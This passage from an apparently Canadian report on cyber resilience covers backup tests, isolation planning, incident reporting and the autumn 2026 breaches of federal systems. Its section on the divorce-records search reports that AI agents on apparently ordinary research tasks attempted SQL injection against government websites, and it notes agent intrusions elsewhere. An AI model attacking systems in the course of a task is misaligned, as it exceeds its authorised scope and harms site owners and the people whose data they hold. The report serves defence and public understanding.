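3. Use only the protected copy and instructions stored elsewhere. Assume that the backup supplier is unavailable, as ConnectWise's service was for eleven days.
4. Restore the settings, the licences and the keys that decrypt the backup as well as the data.
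5. Ask somebody who uses the system every day to do a normal task, such as sending an invoice or finding last Tuesday's deliveries.
6. Look for accounts, credentials and scheduled tasks that an intruder could have left behind, before connecting the system to anything.
7. Compare the total time and the missing data with the limits from the first step.

Restoring a single file is a poor test of how long it would take to restore the whole system. Copying 12 terabytes over a 500-megabit-per-second connection takes at least 53 hours, and checking the result takes longer still. If the food distributor can manage for only one day without its order system, it needs a local copy or a smaller set of essential data to restore first.

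### Running essential services for three months without outside help

Through CIREN, its programme for critical infrastructure, the Cyber Centre applies these ideas to much longer disruptions. It asks every operator of an essential service to prepare to isolate its systems for up to three months, to develop and test plans for operating independently, and to plan for rebuilding its systems. The Centre considers it "very likely" that state-sponsored groups are targeting these operators' networks to disrupt them later.

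Isolation under CIREN means deliberately disconnecting all or part of an organisation's networks from the internet and all other outside networks. The Cyber Centre calls this a last resort, but an operator that waits until everything else has failed may isolate its systems when an intruder is already inside them. Each operator therefore has to decide in advance what will trigger isolation and authorise somebody to order it. For example, a utility might isolate its control systems as soon as it confirms an intruder in its office network, without waiting for signs that the pumps are affected.

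Isolation greatly reduces exposure to new attacks from outside, but it is less certain to stop an intruder who has already reached the controls. Malicious software that needs no further instructions can keep running after the connection is cut, so someone still has to look for it.

The municipal water utility with two remote pumping stations would have to plan for several losses at once:

- **The supplier.** The contractor who adjusts the controllers remotely would have to come in person, or the utility would have to train its own staff. If each station needs a visit every eight hours, three months means 540 visits.
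- **Cloud services.** Billing can stop for a while if the town can cover the missing income. If a cloud program tells the pumps when to start, the utility has to know what they do when the instructions stop.
- **Communications.** Mobile phones may fail, so staff need radios and agreed meeting times. If the phones work but nobody trusts them, a worker who gets an unexpected order to open a valve should call back on a number from a printed list.

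The Cyber Centre also asks operators to identify their breaking points. For this utility, the first might be interrupted chlorine deliveries, a shortage of generator fuel or the exhaustion of a few employees. A computer specialist might not think of these.

In the 2026 survey of industrial security by SANS, a training organisation, every security chief who answered said their plant would keep running through a full compromise of its office systems. Thirty-eight per cent expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62 per cent expected to manage temporarily on manual controls. Help Net Security reports that their engineers, who would have to operate the valves, were less sure. The chiefs' unanimity and the engineers' doubts are both reasons to test the claim. A utility can do this by disconnecting one station for a single shift with staff on site and noting what stops working.

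To rebuild, operators need offline copies of their equipment's built-in software, settings and manuals, and spares for parts that take months to arrive. The Cyber Centre wants them to look for intruders before reconnecting anything, and to complete performance and safety checks before returning to full operation. To find out whether its utility is ready, a council could start by asking who has the authority to order isolation and when staff last ran a station by hand.

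### Reporting an incident

For most organisations, reporting an intrusion to the Cyber Centre is voluntary. They can report through its website or by phone at 1-833-CYBER-88, a number worth printing in case the office network is down. It is best to report soon after isolating the affected accounts or systems, even if much is still unclear. A first report can be short, covering when the activity began, what it affected, what staff have shut off and whether the organisation needs help. Early details can help the Cyber Centre warn other targets. A victim of theft or extortion should also contact the police.

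Legal duties are separate, and a report to the Cyber Centre does not satisfy them all:

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act, not yet in force for incident reports in June 2026 | Designated operators in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport | CSE, with a copy to the regulator | A period set by regulation, at most 72 hours |
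| Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act | Most private businesses, if a breach creates a real risk of significant harm to people | The federal Privacy Commissioner and the people affected | As soon as feasible |
| Provincial privacy laws, including those of Quebec and Alberta | Organisations those laws cover | Usually the provincial privacy commissioner | Varies |

The first law is part of Bill C-8. The law firm Osler wrote in June that cabinet orders would set the starting dates for most of the obligations on operators, and that regulations would settle many practical details. Canadian Government Executive describes the duty as covering "significant" incidents, so operators will need to check how the regulations define that term. An operator that expects the government to designate it should check whether the cabinet has since made an order, and can practise meeting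 the 72-hour limit now.

The privacy rules affect far more organisations. A business must judge how sensitive the information is and how likely somebody is to misuse it, and keep a record of every breach for two years, including those too minor to report. The federal law covers unauthorised access as well as loss and disclosure, so a firm that finds an intruder in its mailboxes can't delay the assessment because nobody has proved that the intruder copied anything. Insurance policies and customer contracts may set shorter deadlines than these laws, and the person who keeps the printed list of phone numbers should keep those deadlines with it.

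## The intrusions into Canadian government systems in autumn 2026

The federal government had a minor public encounter with AI agents before the Cyber Centre published its October bulletin. It involved a search for old divorce records at Library and Archives Canada, which keeps the country's historical documents. A month after the bulletin, a serious breach affected about 125,000 documents in the government's system for military export permits.

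### A search for divorce records

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes 899 requests to the Library and Archives Canada collection search on 28 May and 9 June. The nonprofit research group Transluce published the report on 30 September. It draws on records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Someone had used the archive's page-saving feature to fetch the Canadian pages, looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

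Thirteen of the requests carried attack payloads, text meant to exploit a flaw in the site. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026) identifies these as attempts at SQL injection, which inserts database commands into an ordinary query, and adds that they apparently returned empty pages. Cable and colleagues found no case in their data of an agent obtaining non-public information. But they could see only traffic that passed through outside services, so they would have missed anything sent directly to the library.

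For this site, 899 requests was a small number. Library and Archives Canada's *Technical strain affecting our search tools* blames earlier slowdowns on bots that sometimes made hundreds of requests a minute, a rate at which 899 would arrive in less than ten minutes. An alert based on volume would probably have missed them. An alert that looked for database commands in search queries could have caught the 13 that mattered.

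CSE responded on 29 September, the day before Transluce's report came out, in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026). It said it had "no indication" at that time that anyone had compromised government systems, and that public websites routinely receive automated and potentially malicious requests. Both points are reasonable, but CSE was still assessing the reports, and it did not name the library or explain what it had checked.

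### An ordinary task and a deliberate attack

Nobody knows who sent the agents to the library or what instructions they had. The best clue is a similar case in the United States, where agents made more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website on 17 June, including one attempted SQL injection. The data they were looking for matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well AI systems find obscure facts online. Cable and colleagues concluded that the agents had probably been trying to answer a question about school counsellors and attempted the injection during that search.

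The same explanation would fit the Canadian case, since century-old divorce records are of little use to most criminals, but it is still a guess. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the Canadian requests to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of agents they had linked to the company. According to TechRadar, OpenAI said it was looking into the reports and had contacted Canadian officials.

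The October bulletin is about a different problem, in which a criminal or state group picks a victim and uses agents to break in. A website's owner can't reliably tell from a single request whether it comes from such a group or from an agent on an ordinary task, because either may send the same malicious text. An agent on an ordinary task is likely to stop once it has its answer, and its developer can change the model or the instructions. A spy wants to stay inside the system, and contacting an AI company won't change that.

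An AI agent can breach a system even when its assigned task is innocent. BetaKit (2026) reports that Australia disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into its national healthcare database, and that Google, Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged cyber attacks by agents running on their models. An organisation should therefore block and investigate an intrusion in the same way whether or not it was intended, but wait for evidence of intent before telling the public that criminals or a foreign state are attacking it.

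### The breach at Global Affairs Canada

On Monday 30 November, the government's chief information officer announced that federal staff had detected unauthorised activity inside government networks over the preceding weeks. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), other organisations in Canada and abroad had detected similar incidents. The office warned that departments might take some public pages and services offline while they installed patches, and promised they would notify anyone whose information was affected.

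The same day, Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand identified one of the systems as New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), the website where companies apply for export permits. She said in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026) that the department had learned of the breach on 25 November. The department took the site offline, added protections, tested it and restored service on 28 November. The government has not published the date of the intrusion. Punto Informatico's *Attacco hacker contro siti governativi del Canada* gives it as 25 November, but that is the date the department learned of the breach.

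NEXCOL holds information that would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. The information covers arms, nuclear equipment, aerospace technology, semiconductors and goods with both civilian and military uses, according to ABC Color's *El ciberataque en Canadá robó 125.000 archivos de su control de exportaciones* (2026). Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system* reports that nearly 3,500 of the more than 5,700 permit submissions in 2025 concerned munitions.

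On 1 December Anand said that about 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents had been affected, and that the department had contacted everyone it had identified. That is about 27 documents for each person or organisation. The document count is also about 22 times the number of submissions in 2025, so either the files go back several years or a typical application includes many attachments.

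Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that the attack had compromised "some data". Defence Minister David McGuinty spoke of "a small number of cyber occurrences" and said his department had taken down a military recruitment website, CityNews reported. On 2 December he said the situation was under control and that the recruitment site had lost "no significant material" (Bronskill, 2026, *McGuinty says it's 'difficult to ascribe motive' for apparent cyberattack*).

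CSE's head, Scott Jones, told a conference that day that people should expect disruptions to the digital services they rely on. He saw no reason to panic, because AI helps defenders as well as attackers (Karadeglija (2026), in *‘We are not doomed’*).

According to BNN Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026), the Cyber Centre said on 3 December that it had found one "serious breach", the one at Global Affairs, and no other incident in which information was compromised. It also said that the recruitment site had lost no data, a firmer statement than McGuinty's "no significant material". The Centre considered the intrusion contained, but its assessment could change as the investigation continues, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal cyber agency says export system breach contained to one department* (2026).

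### Affected, accessed or stolen

Many news reports describe the 125,000 documents as stolen. CBC reported a theft, citing unnamed sources, but officials had not confirmed it at the time, according to cash.ch's *Kanada meldet mutmasslich KI-gestützte Cyberangriffe*. Anand described the documents as "affected". Infosecurity Magazine's *Canada Says Export Permit Breach Affected 125,000 Documents* notes that her update did not disclose what they contained or whether anyone had copied them out of the system.

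A company that received a notice should still act as though an outsider has its files. Al Vigier, chief executive of the AI company Caseway, which had not received a notice, described NEXCOL data as a defence firm's product line and customer list in one place. He expects phishing emails that quote a real application number and a real customer (Trinh, 2026, *Why some defence companies feel exposed after the AI Cyberattack on Canada*). Staff who handle export permits can no longer treat such details as proof that a message comes from the government, and should call a number they already have before opening an attachment or changing a payment.

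Companies that never used NEXCOL are also at risk. More than half of Canadian defence exports go to the United States, and the permit files may identify the buyers there. Canadian exporters should warn the foreign customers named in their applications, because the department's notices may not reach them.

### What "appears" leaves open

Officials have established that someone gained unauthorised access to government networks and breached NEXCOL, but they have not publicly established that AI was involved. The chief information officer wrote that the activity "appears to be" the work of malicious actors using AI-enabled tools, and Anand used nearly the same words. Officials have not explained what points to AI, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026).

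The caution soon disappeared from public discussion. By 3 December, CityNews' *Could Canada handle a cyber crisis?* (2026) attributed to McGuinty the view that the attacks were AI-assisted, without the "appears". The government may have good evidence that it can't publish, such as traces of a tool in its logs. But outsiders can examine more evidence in the library case, where Transluce published details of the requests, than in the government breach that affected thousands of people.

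As of 5 December, the government had not said who the attacker was, how they got in or what tool they used. The talk of patches suggests a software flaw. McGuinty said on 1 December that security staff were "creating the patches right now", which could mean that the flaw was in the government's own software or had no fix yet, though he may have been speaking loosely. Departments also install patches as a precaution, so the patching doesn't show how the intruder got into NEXCOL.

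The tool used in Ottawa may have been ARTEX, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Cyber Centre had warned nine days earlier that ARTEX servers were targeting Canadian organisations, but it was also tracking several other tools. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) says the European Union's cyber security team reportedly found ARTEX in the attack on the European Commission. The government has not linked the Ottawa breach to Storm-0940, whose best-documented attack used a backup supplier's credentials, not a government website.

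McGuinty said criminals, states or hackers could be responsible and that motive was "difficult to ascribe". In a speech the same day, he warned that state adversaries establish access to systems they might want to disrupt in a crisis, but he did not connect them with this case. Trinh reports that the chief executive of a robotics company, whom CTV did not name, believes Russia was involved because of Canada's support for Ukraine. The report gives no evidence of Russian involvement beyond this possible motive, and several other countries and many thieves could also have had motives.

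The public may never learn who was responsible. McGuinty said CSE might be unable to name the attacker because of limits on what it can disclose, while Carney said it was possible to "narrow the field". If CSE names no one, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has identified the attacker.

### The bulletin's measures and the public record

The breach came to light exactly one month after the bulletin. That doesn't show that the advice failed, because the public doesn't know whether Global Affairs had followed it or whether the intruder was already inside by 25 October. The public record allows only a partial check of the eight measures:

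| Measure | What the government has disclosed | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Nothing | Whether NEXCOL's administrators and users had it |
| Limits on access | Nothing | Which account or program could open so many documents |
| Review of outside applications | Nothing | Whether any supplier could reach NEXCOL |
| Patching and removing services | Possible shutdowns while departments patch | When each fix became available and when staff installed it |
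| Logs and monitoring | Federal staff detected the activity | How long the intruder had been inside |
| Authority to isolate | Departments took NEXCOL and the recruitment site offline | Who decided, and how quickly |
| Practice | A plan for managing cyber incidents | When departments last rehearsed it |
| Separation and backups | Only one department has a confirmed data breach | Whether barriers stopped the intruder, and whether the backups were safe |

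Isolation is the easiest to assess. Global Affairs stopped a service that exporters depend on and had it running again within three days of discovering the breach. The recruitment site shows the drawback of isolating systems as a precaution. CityNews reported on the morning of 3 December that the site was still down, and later that day the Cyber Centre said it had found no loss of data there. The shutdown was still defensible, because nobody could have been sure of that when the suspicious activity appeared.

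Detection is harder to judge because "several weeks" is the period over which staff noticed activity across government networks, not the time that one intruder spent in NEXCOL. The department's monitoring was excellent if it detected the intruder within an hour, but poor if the intruder had been reading permit files since October. The figure of 125,000 documents is also ambiguous. Officials may have counted the files the intruder opened, which would require good logs, or all the files the intruder could have reached.

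The dates are clearest for notification, which isn't among the eight measures. On 30 November, five days after the department learned of the breach, Anand told officials to contact users, and reported the next day that they had. The department probably needed some of that time to work out whom to contact, but exporters meanwhile had no warning that somebody might use their permit details against them. An early notice to every NEXCOL user, followed by a specific one to those affected, would have warned exporters sooner but worried some people unnecessarily.

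### The Auditor General's findings and the official reply

The most detailed independent criticism of federal readiness came a year before the breach. In October 2025, Auditor General Karen Hogan reported "significant gaps" in the government's cyber security services, monitoring and response to attacks, according to Global News' *‘Significant gaps’ in government’s cybersecurity services* (2025). Federal organisations followed different security policies, and not all of them had CSE's defence sensors. CSE officials told Hogan that this uneven coverage affected their ability to defend government networks.

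Hogan also found that CSE and Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's computing, had no complete and current list of the government's devices. Shared Services had started one in 2017 and never finished it. Without a full list, it is harder to find and patch vulnerable devices. In August 2024, 14 months before the audit appeared, the Government of Canada's *Improving GC Cyber Security Health* had told departments to "aggressively remediate" flaws that attackers were known to exploit and to make measurable progress in tracking their equipment.

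Her third finding concerned a January 2024 attack in which poor information sharing delayed the response and gave the attacker "prolonged access" to personal information. Global News does not name the department, but it may have been Global Affairs, which suffered a breach that month. Daily Hive's *Investigation ongoing after Global Affairs Canada hit by cyber attack* (2024) reports that the Global Affairs breach exposed the personal information of users and employees, and that the department responded by cutting off remote access to its network across the country. The NEXCOL breach was therefore at least Global Affairs' second in three years.

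The agencies accepted Hogan's recommendations. In a joint statement, the two responsible ministers said the government was continuing to invest in monitoring and real-time detection. The remarks Global News quoted gave no completion date for the unfinished inventory. The agencies may have fixed some of the gaps since then. It is not public whether NEXCOL had CSE's sensors.

After the breach, Anand said Global Affairs had "robust" security measures. Carney described Canada's defences as "very strong" and said the country also had offensive capabilities, which it would use if appropriate. The chief information officer's November statement, issued with the news that intruders had got in, praised the government's "world-class cyber defence tools". CSE had used the same sentence word for word in September, alongside news of failed attempts. Such praise gives the public nothing to check, but one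 breach doesn't prove that the tools are bad, since the Five Eyes agencies had warned in June that "breaches will occur" (Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*).

AI Minister Evan Solomon announced $2 million on 3 December for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study cyber defence, including ways to detect AI-enabled attacks earlier. He did not directly answer when reporters asked whether CSE and the government's own defences needed more money, according to Head Topics' *Solomon announces $2M for AI cybersecurity defence*. The research may help in a few years, but it won't complete the inventory of devices. Members of Parliament who want to test the official assurances could ask how many federal organisations now have CSE's sensors, how complete the inventory is, and how long departments took to install their last ten urgent patches.
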